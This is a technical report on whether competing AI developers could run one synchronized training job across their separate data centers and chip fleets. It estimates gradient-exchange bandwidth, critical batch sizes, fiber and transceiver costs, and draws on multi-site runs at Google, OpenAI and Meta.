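# Technical feasibility of training one AI model across rival firms' data centers and chips

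## What would it mean for rival firms' machines to share one training run?

Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts text well or solves the tasks its developers set. The biggest runs use tens of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Accelerators are chips for AI arithmetic, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. So far a single company has directed each of these runs, on machines it owns or rents. A merged run would train one model on machines that several competing developers control, on separate campuses with separate power supplies and different makes of chip. Whether it could work depends mainly on what data the machines must exchange during training, how often they must exchange it, and how long they can wait for it.

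### One training step

Developers first split their text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A run then repeats a cycle called the training step many thousands of times. In each step, the machines load a batch of text, often several million tokens. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order. Each layer multiplies its input by its own grid of parameters and passes the result on, until the last layer outputs a guess at every next token. The machines compare these guesses with the real text to compute the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the guesses were. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction and strength of the change needed to lower the loss. An update rule called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly,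 and the next step begins with a new batch.

One chip could do all of this for a small model. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates how large a model one chip can hold. With a common optimizer, each parameter takes up ten bytes of memory: two for the parameter itself and eight for the running averages that the optimizer keeps. A TPU v5p, an older Google chip, has 96 gigabytes, so it can hold at most about 9 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from early 2025, has 671 billion, which by the same rule would fill seventy such chips before they processed any text. So the machines have to divide the model among themselves, and to finish in reasonable time they have to divide the data too.

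### Dividing the work

Data parallelism gives each group of accelerators a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups don't need to communicate during the forward pass. In the backward pass, each group computes its own gradient, and the groups must combine these gradients before updating, or their copies of the model would drift apart. They do this with an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients and gives every group the total. The traffic is heavy because the gradient has one value for every model parameter, but it occurs only once per step. The last layer's gradient is ready while the backward pass is still working on earlier layers, so the transfer can start early and much of it can overlap with computation.

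How much of it hides is a matter of simple proportion. Let *b* be the number of tokens that one group handles per step, *C* the arithmetic operations per second of one chip, and *W* the bytes per second that each chip can send to other groups. The backward pass takes a time proportional to *b/C*. The exchange takes a time proportional to 1/*W*, with the same constant in front, because the gradient has the same size however much text went into it. The chips therefore stay busy as long as

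*b > C/W*.

For TPU v5p chips, How To Scale Your Model puts this threshold at about 71,000 tokens per pod, a block of up to 8,960 chips joined by fast links. A batch of two million tokens split across two pods gives each about a million, well above the threshold. But this figure assumes that each chip has 6.25 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between pods. At a tenth of that speed, each pod would need ten times as many tokens. Developers cannot always compensate by enlarging the batch, because beyond a certain size the gradient has little noise left and adding more text to the same step improves the model very little.

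In pipeline parallelism, different groups of machines hold different layers of the model. Each group runs its layers and passes the intermediate results, known as activations, to the next group. In the backward pass, the corresponding corrections travel the other way. These transfers involve little data and cross only one boundary at a time. However, the group with the first layers is idle while the later groups work. Engineers reduce this idle time by splitting the batch into many small pieces and feeding them through one after another.

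Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across chips. Each chip holds only part of every intermediate result, so the chips must exchange activations before and after each block of the model, in both the forward and backward passes, and wait for the data before continuing. For most models on the TPU v5p, this exchange takes longer than the arithmetic once more than 8 to 16 chips share a layer. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs* lists expert parallelism alongside the other three as a main technique. It applies to models whose layers contain many specialist parts, called experts, with each token using only a few. When the experts are on different accelerators, the accelerators must send tokens to the right experts and collect the results at every such layer, in both passes.

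Large runs combine these methods, and where each is used depends on the network. Meta's *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for a cluster that fills several buildings. The GPUs holding each copy of the model sit in one building, or in one zone of it, and only data parallelism runs between buildings, because it tolerates delay best. A merged run would most naturally extend this pattern. Each firm would keep whole copies of the model within its own sites, and the firms would exchange gradients.

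### The cost of waiting

Frontier developers mostly train synchronously, with every accelerator waiting for all the others before each update. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives an example in which the machines take four seconds to process a batch and one second to exchange the results, so they spend 80 percent of their time computing. If the same exchange takes 60 seconds over the public Internet, that share falls to 6.25 percent.

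Slow chips do similar damage. One chip that runs 10 percent slow makes the whole run 10 percent slower, as Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros point out in *Multi-Datacenter Training* (2024). They describe a run at ByteDance in which a growing number of chips slowed slightly. Utilization, the share of the accelerators' peak arithmetic speed that training uses, fell from 40 to 30 percent until engineers removed the slow chips and restarted the run. On a million GPUs, the same loss would equal 250,000 idle GPUs. Rival firms' chips would differ in speed from the first day because their designs differ.

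Utilization does not cover time lost to breakdowns and restarts, so engineers also measure goodput, the share of allotted machine time that goes into training steps that count. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that one ByteDance system reached 55.2 percent utilization on 12,288 GPUs, and another spent 97 percent of its time on effective training over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The two measures multiply, so a run with both figures would turn about 54 percent of the hardware's theoretical capacity into training. A merged run could score poorly on either measure, and a high score on one would be weak evidence of a high score on the other.

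### Three levels of network

The links inside a rack are extremely fast. Nvidia's GB300 racks join 72 GPUs, each with a specified bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second, or 0.9 in each direction. Tensor and expert parallelism mostly use these links. Google's fast links extend across a whole pod of thousands of chips.

Each GPU in a GB300 system connects to other racks in the same building at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second each way, a ninth of the speed inside the rack. Messages also take longer to arrive. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) reports that in Meta's clusters, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone 15 times, and a message to a neighboring building 30 times. Machines also share the longer links, which can't carry all the traffic the machines could send at once. The ratio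 of that potential traffic to the link's capacity, called oversubscription, is 2.8 to 1 between zones and between buildings in Meta's clusters. It was 7 to 1 between zones in the network that trained Meta's Llama 3 model.

Networks between sites, a level the industry calls scale-across, vary far more because their capacity depends on how much optical fiber and equipment a company has installed. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) cites an oversubscription of about 4.5 to 1 at Meta and says that capacity between training clusters may reach petabytes (thousands of terabytes) per second. Microsoft's wide-area AI network, which links data centers in different regions, carries up to 400 terabits (50 terabytes) per second, according to a 2025 speech by the executive Scott Guthrie, quoted by the supercomputing specialist Lockwood. That is at most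 a twentieth of the capacity the paper describes. If 100,000 accelerators shared Microsoft's network equally, each would have 4 gigabits per second, one two-hundredth of its connection inside the building.

Adding fiber increases capacity but doesn't reduce the delay caused by distance. Patel and colleagues calculate that a signal takes 43.2 milliseconds to cross the United States and return, excluding delays in the equipment along the way. A few such trips are tolerable if the machines exchange gradients once per step and each step lasts several seconds. Tensor parallelism is unworkable over this distance because, in a model with 100 layers and four unavoidable exchanges per layer, one-way travel alone would add more than eight seconds to every step.

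Engineers greatly reduce long-distance traffic by doing the all-reduce in stages. The machines at each site first add up their gradients locally, and each machine keeps one slice of the site's total. Only these slices cross to the other sites, where they are added to the matching slices. Each site then distributes the finished sum among its own machines. Congestion can still slow training. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* notes that operators give cross-site traffic lower priority than local traffic, and that every packet lost and resent on the long links directly lengthens the training step.

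### Who uses which chips

In 2026 no two of the leading developers have quite the same mix of hardware. OpenAI relies mostly on Nvidia GPUs, which it rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from the research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* also lists Amazon's cloud and the chipmakers AMD, Broadcom and Cerebras as partners, and The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to renting large amounts of capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips. OpenAI's first chip of its own, which it unveiled with Broadcom in June 2026, is for inference, the running of finished models, so it could at most generate data for a training run.

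Anthropic has the most varied fleet. Its prospectus lists Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). The company spent years on software that assigns each workload to a chip and a cloud provider. That experience is valuable for any merger, but the prospectus describes only choosing a chip for each job, which is much easier than running one job on several makes of chip at once.

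Google DeepMind works mostly on TPUs, but Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia GPUs made up about a quarter of the AI computing capacity its parent company owned at the end of 2025. Meta has long trained on Nvidia GPUs, and AMD chips make up about a fifth of the fleet it owns. In February 2026 it agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts' worth of AMD's newer chips, with shipments due to begin in the second half of the year (Fortune, 2026). It has also reportedly rented TPUs to develop new models (The Decoder, *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*). SpaceX, which has its own AI division, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and the machines it provides to Anthropic are Nvidia GPUs.

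The cloud companies overlap in a similar way. By Epoch AI's count, Google held more AI computing capacity than any other owner at the end of 2025, thanks to its TPUs. Amazon offers Trainium and Nvidia chips, while Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave depend mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. A merger of those two developers would therefore, in practice, join machines in the data centers of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and others. These companies run the networks, and some of them also build competing models.

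### Where a merger of rivals fits

Kryś and colleagues classify training runs by whether one or several parties contribute computing power and whether the hardware is in one or several locations. They give real models as examples of three of the four combinations.

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI | GPT-4.5, from OpenAI |
| Many parties | No known example | INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect and outside contributors |

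A merger of rivals would have little in common with INTELLECT-1, although these two questions put them in the same cell of the table. INTELLECT-1 is a model of 10 billion parameters, trained on GPUs on different continents over ordinary Internet connections. Kryś and colleagues reserve the word "decentralised" for community projects of this kind, which have no central coordinator, and use "distributed" for centrally coordinated training on distant machines, as with GPT-4.5. A merger would have a few very large contributors, private fiber and presumably a joint body in charge, so it would be closer to "distributed" training. The engineering evidence from single firms that train across several sites is therefore more relevant than the table suggests, and experience with volunteers' machines is useful mainly for what it shows about slow links. Neither cell provides evidence about large fleets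 of different chips.

If two developers rent from the same cloud company, some of their machines may already be on the same campus. Connecting those machines would avoid the problem of training across distant sites, but they would be only part of each developer's fleet.

### Degrees of merging

"One training run" can describe arrangements that place very different demands on the network. In the strictest arrangement, all machines at all sites train in step. Every site finishes its share of the batch, the sites combine their gradients, and none starts the next batch until the update is complete. Apart from small rounding differences, the result is the model that a single cluster would have produced from the same data, but every step runs at the pace of the slowest site and the slowest link.

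Each site could instead train its own copy of the model for many steps and merge it with the others only occasionally, as in DiLoCo, a family of methods that Google researchers introduced in 2023. In the Internet example of Kryś and colleagues, merging every 500 steps instead of every step raises the share of time spent computing from 6.25 to over 97 percent. That figure measures only how busy the chips are. The model's quality could differ, because copies that train separately for half an hour no longer perform the same calculation as machines that merge after every step.

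Alternatively, a single core site could make all the updates while the others supply it with data. This suits reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives scores and learns from them. The attempts, or rollouts, need only forward passes, and Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward to backward passes as high as 1,000 to 1. The outlying sites send text and scores to the core and periodically fetch a fresh copy of the model. They never handle gradients, so their chips don't need to match those at the core. Whether supplying data counts as helping to train the model is partly a matter of definition, but it affects how much of the pooled computing power counts as useful. These arrangements can also be combined. For example, two nearby campuses might train in step, a third might join as an island, and the remaining sites might produce rollouts.

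Several problems could defeat a merged run. The distance between sites limits how much data they can exchange and how soon it arrives. Chips from different makers differ in speed, in communication software and in how they round numbers. Failures become more frequent as machines are added, and without special precautions, one broken GPU among 100,000 can force all of them back to the last saved copy of the model. Each site's power supply must also cope with huge numbers of accelerators working and pausing at the same moment. Finally, the firms would need time to connect their networks, adapt their software and test the whole system, and the largest firm could already be training alone during that time.

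## How much data must the sites exchange, and can optical fiber carry it?

Rival firms' sites can train synchronously only if each gradient exchange takes much less time than the computing between exchanges. A few numbers are enough to estimate both durations.

### The time for one exchange

Let *N* be the number of parameters in the model, *p* the number of bits the sites send per parameter, *W* the bits per second that the link carries in each direction, and *d* its length in kilometers. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometer of glass fiber. An exchange between two sites therefore takes about

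*N × p / W + d × 5 microseconds.*

The first term is the time to transmit the gradient. The second is the delay before the last bit arrives at the other end.

With a model of 5 trillion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each site sends 80 trillion bits, or 80 terabits. In October 2026 WhiteFiber, a company that operates GPU clouds, began offering a link that joins two data centers 83 km apart and carries 136 terabits per second, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*. The link uses 12 strands of dark fiber, which is fiber already in the ground that a customer lights with its own equipment. On this link, the exchange would take 0.6 seconds, or 1.2 seconds if 136 terabits per second is the total for both directions. At 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than most businesses' Internet connections, it would take about 53 minutes.

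The signal delay over 83 km is only 0.4 milliseconds, and even from coast to coast it would be a small fraction of the transmission time. But distance makes congestion harder to control. Accelerators send their gradients in synchronized bursts, and Haim (2026) explains in *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* that ordinary links between data centers lose packets under such bursts. When a switch at the far end signals that it is overloaded, the traffic reaching it does not slow for 0.83 milliseconds, because the warning has to travel back to the sender and the reduced traffic has to travel out. At full speed, another 14 gigabytes arrive in that time. The switches on WhiteFiber's link therefore have large memories, called deep buffers, to hold the excess. The required buffer size grows in proportion to both the speed and the length of the link.

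With more than two sites, engineers can use a ring all-reduce. The sites cut the gradient into as many slices as there are sites. Each slice travels around the ring, and every site adds its own values to the slice as it passes. The totals then continue around the ring until every site has them. If the sites send in both directions at once, each link carries slightly less than one full gradient each way, however many sites take part. Every slice crosses nearly all of the links, so the slowest link limits the speed of the whole ring.

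### The time between exchanges

A run that processes *D* tokens in batches of *B* tokens makes *D/B* updates. If the length of the run is fixed, the time available for each batch is that length multiplied by *B/D*. Larger batches leave more time for each exchange and let more machines work in parallel, but both benefits fade beyond a point called the critical batch size.

Doubling a small batch lets the model reach the same quality in about half as many updates. Doubling a large one, whose gradient has little noise left, saves far fewer. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, express the trade-off in a pair of formulas. To reach a given quality with batch size *B*, a run needs

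*tokens = D*<sub>min</sub> *× (1 + B/B*<sub>crit</sub>*)*

*updates = S*<sub>min</sub> *× (1 + B*<sub>crit</sub>*/B)*

Here *D*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of tokens that could suffice, *S*<sub>min</sub> is the smallest number of updates, and *B*<sub>crit</sub> is the critical batch size. At the critical batch size, the run needs twice the minimum number of both tokens and updates. Half of its arithmetic then makes the run faster without improving the model's quality.

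Under these formulas, rivals could save only a limited amount of time by training in step. Suppose a firm already trains at the critical batch size and an equally large rival joins it, doubling the batch. The number of updates falls from 2 to 1.5 times the minimum, so the run finishes 25 percent sooner with twice the machines. A second such rival would bring the total to three times the machines and cut the original time by a third. A firm training at a quarter of the critical size would gain more from its first partner, because the updates would fall from 5 to 3 times the minimum, cutting the time by 40 percent.

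The partners could instead keep the batch the same size and divide it among twice as many machines. Each step would then take half as long, but the exchange would take as long as before, so its share of the step would double.

Training a larger model on more data is a more attractive use of the pooled machines, and it also raises the limit. Bergsma and colleagues trained about 400 models and found that the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the training data and does not depend on the size of the model. In tokens, their fitted formula is about 96 × *D*<sub>min</sub><sup>0.462</sup>. Suppose a merger quadruples the computing power, and the partners use it to double both the model and the data in the same number of days. The critical batch grows by 38 percent while the data doubles, so each step must be 31 percent shorter. The gradient also doubles in size, so the links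 must be 2.9 times as fast to keep the exchange at the same share of the step. The capacity that the sites need therefore grows somewhat more slowly than their combined computing power.

If the 5-trillion-parameter model needs at least 50 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 206 million tokens. Training at that batch size takes 100 trillion tokens and 486,000 updates, which leaves 17.8 seconds per step in a 100-day run. An exchange over WhiteFiber's link would add 3.3 percent to each step, or twice that if 136 terabits is the total for both directions. These are worst cases, because much of the transfer can overlap with the backward pass.

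### How firm is the limit?

Two independent results support the formula. Bergsma and colleagues applied it to BERT, an early language model, and got a critical batch of about 12 million tokens. Engineers had earlier found that BERT trained no faster with a batch of 16.8 million tokens than with one half that size. Zhang and colleagues, using a different training method and different data, found that the critical batch grew with the amount of data to the power of 0.47, almost the same as the formula's 0.462. But Bergsma and colleagues' largest training set had 549 billion tokens, about a ninetieth of the 50 trillion assumed here, and their largest model had 3.3 billion parameters.

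Developers may also stay well below the critical size if they care more about saving data and computing power than about finishing early. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, fitted a formula for the batch size that gets the best model out of a fixed amount of data. For 100 trillion tokens, it gives about 56 million tokens per batch, close to the maximum of 63 million that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Steps would then last less than 5 seconds, and the same 0.6-second exchange would add 12 percent to each step if none of it overlapped with computation. A merged run that prioritized speed would therefore strain the network less than one that prioritized saving data and computing power.

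A more basic objection concerns the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Many large runs now keep it constant for most of the training and lower it only at the end. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found that the classic trade-off does not hold during the constant phase. In their experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, larger batches needed more data to reach a given loss early in training, but less data later on. The best batch size grew as training went on. Raising the batch in stages from 2 million to 6 million tokens gave a consistently lower training loss than a fixed batch of 4 million.

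If this holds for much larger models, it favors a merger. The partners could begin at one site, where frequent exchanges are easy, and bring in the others once the best batch size has grown. The limit would still apply at any given moment. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes runs in which larger batches reduced the number of updates almost proportionally up to a point, then gave diminishing returns.

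### A ten-gigawatt run on paper

The most detailed public plan for training in step over long distances is Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* It describes a single 10-gigawatt run, which would draw more power than the largest plant in the United States can produce. The plan would put a new data center next to each of 23 gas plants in the eastern half of the country, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fiber would join the sites, which together would hold about 3.7 million Nvidia GPUs.

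Epoch AI deliberately chose a heavy task for this fleet, training a model of 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. It extrapolated a batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from Bergsma and colleagues. At that size, the run needs 1.8 million updates, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI aimed to keep each exchange below 5 percent of that time, or about a quarter of a second.

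The gradient of such a model is about 1.15 petabits. Links of 6 petabits per second transmit it in 190 milliseconds, the signal delay around the ring adds 24 milliseconds, and the switches at each site add 28 microseconds. Epoch AI puts the total at about 220 milliseconds. Even if none of this communication overlapped with computation, it would add less than five days to the 100-day run.

Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large undersea cable between the United States and Europe. On land, the main way to add capacity is to lay more fibers. Epoch AI assumes that each pair of fibers carries 64 colors of light at 800 gigabits per second each. At that rate, 120 pairs are enough, and they fit in one standard cable. Digging the trench costs about $53,000 per kilometer and the fiber $6,700 per kilometer, for a total of $290 million. Switches bring the total to $410 million,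 which is less than 0.2% of the $240 billion that Epoch AI allows for the buildings ($90 billion) and the racks of GPUs ($150 billion).

### Checking the estimate

The batch time is slightly overestimated. Bergsma and colleagues define the critical batch size as the one at which a run uses twice the minimum data, so a run of 2,000 trillion tokens corresponds to a minimum of 1,000 trillion. The critical batch is then about 820 million tokens, a step lasts 3.5 seconds, and the exchange takes 6 percent of it. Schaipp's data-saving formula would shrink the batch to about 300 million tokens and raise the share to 17 percent. Neither figure would make the plan infeasible, since part of the exchange can overlap with computation and extra fiber is cheap. The extrapolation is a larger source of uncertainty, because 2,000 trillion tokens is more than 3,600 times the largest training set in the underlying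 experiments.

Real links may also carry less per fiber pair than Epoch AI assumed. WhiteFiber's 12 strands form six pairs, so 136 terabits per second comes to about 23 per pair if all six carry traffic, less than half of Epoch AI's 51. At that rate the ring would need about 265 pairs, or 530 strands. These would fit in a single cable, since manufacturers now sell cables with 1,728 strands or more, according to IEEE ComSoc's *How will fiber and equipment vendors meet the increased demand* (2025).

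The most important omission from Epoch AI's budget is the transceivers, the modules that turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per second each, a 6-petabit-per-second link needs 7,500 at each end, and the 23 links of the ring need 345,000. At $10,000 apiece, they would cost about $3.5 billion, more than eight times as much as the rest of the network.

Amplifiers are another weak point in Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves them out of the total. Epoch AI estimated in a note that they would cost $500 to $1,000 per kilometer, or less than $9 per kilometer for each of the 120 pairs. That looks low given what Gage, of the optical equipment maker Ciena, writes about such routes. Over long distances, stations along the way must boost the light, and a traditional amplifier unit serves only one pair of fibers. The amplifiers for a route with hundreds of pairs would fill whole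 buildings, each needing land and power. Ciena has developed a much denser version for this market. Its customers want to avoid such stations "at all costs" for links within a region.

Prices have also risen since Epoch AI made its estimate. The market research firm TrendForce expects the long-distance fiber that connects AI data centers to cost about 2.8 times as much in 2026 as in 2025, according to 蘇 (2026), *AI引爆光纖荒！供應吃緊至2028年 電信商長約搶貨*. If that increase applied to the whole ring, it would add about $60 million. The network operator RETN says optical equipment prices have risen about 50 percent since January, according to EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026).

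The $410 million is therefore probably several times too low. Epoch AI's broader conclusion still holds, because even $4 billion would be less than 2 percent of the cost of the data centers and their racks. The technology also looks less unusual than it did. An earlier Epoch AI study of how far training could grow by 2030 expected links of 4 to 20 petabits per second by then. Gage reports that customers now ask for tens of petabits per second between sites, which is at or above the top of that range.

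### Campuses that were not planned as a network

Epoch AI's plan assumes new sites along a convenient route, one type of chip, one operator, and fiber used only for the training run. A merger of rivals would start with none of these advantages.

The locations would be fixed, because each company built its campuses where it found land and electricity. Rivals' campuses are often in different regions, so most links between them would need amplifier stations. The campuses would also differ greatly in size, but the size of the gradient depends only on the model. A campus with 2 percent of the accelerators would therefore need links as fast as those of the largest campus, even though it would contribute only 2 percent of the computing.

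For very large models, the bandwidth required between sites sets a minimum size for a useful site. Each GPU rack in Epoch AI's plan can send out 28.8 terabits per second. To fill two links of 6 petabits per second each, a site needs at least 417 racks, or about 30,000 GPUs, even if they use their ports for nothing else. The smallest site in the plan has 1,530. An existing campus might have enough racks but lack a fast enough path from them to the edge of the property, because its builders expected most traffic to stay inside.

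If all sites use the same type of chip, it is simple to give each site a share of the batch that matches its computing power, so that they all finish together. Different chips make that balance harder to find and keep. Their gradients may also be incompatible, a problem that fiber cannot solve.

The lack of a common operator is clearest in the connections that rival clouds sell today. In August 2026, *Introducing Azure Multicloud Interconnect for AWS* (Annamalai, 2026) announced a private connection between Microsoft's cloud and Amazon's. The service is aimed at AI workloads and is free during its preview (de Looper, 2026, *Microsoft and AWS launch a managed multicloud interconnect*). It runs at 100 gigabits per second (ServerNews, 2026, *Microsoft и Amazon представили 100-Гбит/с «мост» для простой связи Azure и AWS*), so matching WhiteFiber's link would take 1,360 such connections. Still,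 the service shows that competitors can agree on how to join their networks, since it builds on open specifications that Amazon and Google developed in 2025.

The table below applies the exchange-time formula, without signal delay, to the 5-trillion-parameter model and compares the result with the 17.8-second step calculated above.

| Link between two sites | Capacity per second | One exchange | Relative to the step |
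|---|---|---|---|
| Slow private line | 25 gigabits | 53 minutes | 180 times as long |
| Microsoft–Amazon cloud connection | 100 gigabits | 13 minutes | 45 times as long |
| WhiteFiber's link | 136 terabits | 0.6 seconds | 3.3 percent |
| Microsoft's wide-area AI network, if one run had all of it | 400 terabits | 0.2 seconds | 1.1 percent |
| Epoch AI's planned ring | 6 petabits | 0.01 seconds | less than 0.1 percent |

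To keep the exchange below 5 percent of each training step, the rivals would need about 90 terabits per second on every link, or four pairs of fiber at WhiteFiber's rate per strand. For a model of this size, they would not need to dig a new trench if a telecom company had a few unused pairs to lease along the route. Models ten times as large would need far more capacity, and the petabit networks that Gage describes would become relevant. The connections that rival clouds currently offer each other are too slow for training in step, so sites using them could cooperate only by exchanging data far less often.

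Leased fiber would still need protection against cuts, because a synchronized training run halts when one site drops out. According to 凤凰网's *AI热潮推高光网络设备价格，有运营商等交付最久得等一年半* (2026), RETN's customers used to ask for two lines to a distant location and now want at least four. Extra lines help only if they follow separate routes, since a single digger can sever every cable in a shared duct. A physically separate line can cost €1,800 a month, compared with €600 for an ordinary one. Those prices are for far smaller connections than a merged run would use, but the threefold difference suggests that reliability could cost more than capacity.

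The rivals would also have to compete with other buyers for fiber. TrendForce estimates that world demand in 2026 exceeds supply by 180 million strand-kilometers and expects shortages until at least 2028. Epoch AI's entire ring, for a 10-gigawatt run, would use only 1.2 million strand-kilometers, about 0.2 percent of the year's demand. The difficulty would be getting it on time, because large buyers have begun to reserve supplies years ahead. In September, for example, the telecom company Verizon signed a contract with the manufacturer Corning for 129 million strand-kilometers between 2027 and 2032. The modules at the ends of the fiber are scarce too, and TrendForce (2026) describes buyers using long-term contracts to secure key components. RETN reports that optical equipment typically takes 12 to 15 months to arrive, up from about three.

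## How far have single firms already spread one training run?

Companies have trained large models synchronously across several data centers since at least 2023, and Nvidia has done so across two sites about 1,000 km apart. The evidence is much stronger for short distances. Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, but only over short links between buildings, while Nvidia's long-distance test used 3,072 GPUs.

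### Gemini and GPT-4.5

Google's December 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models describes an early large example. Google trained the largest version, Gemini Ultra, on TPU v4 chips in several data centers. It split the model across the chips within each pod of 4,096 and used data parallelism between pods, with all pods training in step. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes a similar arrangement with pods of 8,960 TPU v5p chips, also in several data centers. Neither report gives the number of pods, the distance between the data centers or the capacity of the links.

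Those details matter because two "data centers" can be neighboring buildings. Patel and colleagues describe three Google campuses around Omaha, roughly 24 km from each other, and a fourth about 80 km away in Lincoln. Signal delay is negligible over such distances, so Google could plausibly have spread a run across these campuses, but the Gemini reports don't confirm that it did.

OpenAI revealed even less about GPT-4.5. When the company launched the model in February 2025, its staff said they had trained it in several data centers at the same time. They didn't name the sites or say whether the sites combined their results at every training step or less often.

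### Meta's runs across buildings

Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 16,000 GPUs in one building. Its buildings typically have a few tens of megawatts each, too little for the much larger cluster it wanted next, so it emptied five working data centers at one location and within months had a single cluster of 129,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs (Meta, 2025).

*ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden et al., 2026) reports that Meta has trained on more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings since Llama 4, with high utilization and a stable network. Oversubscription between buildings ranges from about 3 to 1 to 8 to 1, but this causes little trouble because only 11.3 percent of traffic leaves a building. Ninety-nine percent of packets between buildings arrive within 85 microseconds, compared with 40 microseconds inside a building. Switches marked fewer than 1 in 10,000 packets between buildings for congestion,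 a lower rate than inside the buildings.

But these buildings are close together. Li and colleagues place Meta's production links at the short end of a range that starts at around 10 km, so the success of those links is only weak evidence that training would work across regions hundreds of kilometers apart.

### Why gradients cross the longest links

Meta's engineers divide the work using data, pipeline, tensor, expert and context parallelism, the last of which splits long texts across chips. Tensor, context and expert parallelism stay within one zone of a building, pipeline parallelism runs between zones, and only data parallelism runs between buildings.

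The main reason is that most data-parallel communication can happen during computation. Meta uses a memory-saving form of data parallelism in which each group of GPUs stores only part of the parameters and fetches the rest from other groups, one layer at a time. Each layer requires two exchanges per step, one for its parameters and one for its gradient. The GPUs can fetch the next layer's parameters while they compute the current layer, and the gradient transfers overlap with the backward pass as usual. Only the exchange for the first layer has no computation to overlap with, so the GPUs have to wait for it to finish.

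Pipeline parallelism is less tolerant of delay. A group of GPUs can't start on a microbatch, a small piece of the batch, until the previous group's activations arrive. Each group processes its layers in blocks called chunks, and every chunk needs one transfer per microbatch in the forward pass and another in the backward pass. Meta's production workload has one layer per chunk, so a pipeline spanning two buildings would send data between them hundreds of times per step.

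Li and colleagues also give formulas for the amount of data. Let *H* be the width of the model, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers, and let *F* be the width of a layer's feed-forward part. *S* is the number of tokens in a sequence and *m* the number of sequences in a microbatch. *TP* and *CP* are the numbers of GPUs among which tensor and context parallelism divide the work. One transfer between pipeline stages is then roughly

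*2 × (H/TP) × (S/CP) × m.*

For a dense model, which has no separate experts, data parallelism sends about this much per layer in each step:

*(4H² + 3HF)/TP.*

Only the pipeline's total grows with the amount of text in the step, because its formula counts activations and the other counts parameters.

For the largest Llama 3 model (*H* = 16,384 and *F* = 53,248), data parallelism sends about 3.7 billion values per layer in each step, while a pipeline transfer for one sequence of 8,192 tokens comes to about 270 million. These figures set *CP* to 1 and leave out the division by *TP*, which affects both methods equally. With one layer per chunk, the two methods send similar amounts at around 14 microbatches, and at 50 the pipeline sends 3.6 times as much as data parallelism.

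In a merged run, each copy of the model could realistically process about 50 sequences per step. The previous section estimated a batch of 206 million tokens for a 5-trillion-parameter model, which works out to about 50 sequences of 8,192 tokens per copy if a million accelerators hold 500 copies. At that number, exchanging gradients would put less load on the long links for a dense model with Llama 3's proportions.

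Li and colleagues compared data parallelism and pipeline parallelism across slow links by training a dense 17-billion-parameter model on 64 H100 GPUs, with artificial limits on the bandwidth between groups of GPUs. At 44 microbatches per step, the two methods were about equally fast up to an oversubscription of 4 to 1, but data parallelism was 28 percent faster at 16 to 1. Halving the batch closed that gap, and with still smaller batches pipeline parallelism was faster.

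### Why experts can reverse the choice

For models with experts, the amount that data parallelism sends per layer becomes

*(4H² + 3H × F*<sub>e</sub> *× E/EP)/TP,*

where *E* is the number of experts, *F*<sub>e</sub> the width of each, and *EP* the number of GPUs among which expert parallelism divides them. Every expert has its own parameters, and data parallelism must exchange all of them. The activations that a pipeline sends don't grow with the number of experts.

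Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active for any one token. The model's gradient is therefore about 29 times as large as that of a dense model with 35 billion parameters, although the two need roughly the same arithmetic per token.

Li and colleagues tested a 40-billion-parameter model on 128 H100 GPUs. They divided the experts among 16 GPUs, so each GPU held one expert when the model had 16 and eight when it had 128. Pipeline parallelism was faster over the long links once oversubscription exceeded 4 to 1, and was 49 percent faster with 128 experts and 16 to 1 oversubscription. Simulations based on a production run with 8,000 GPUs in two buildings gave a similar result. Higher oversubscription lengthened the steps substantially when data parallelism crossed between the buildings, but had little effect when pipeline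 parallelism did.

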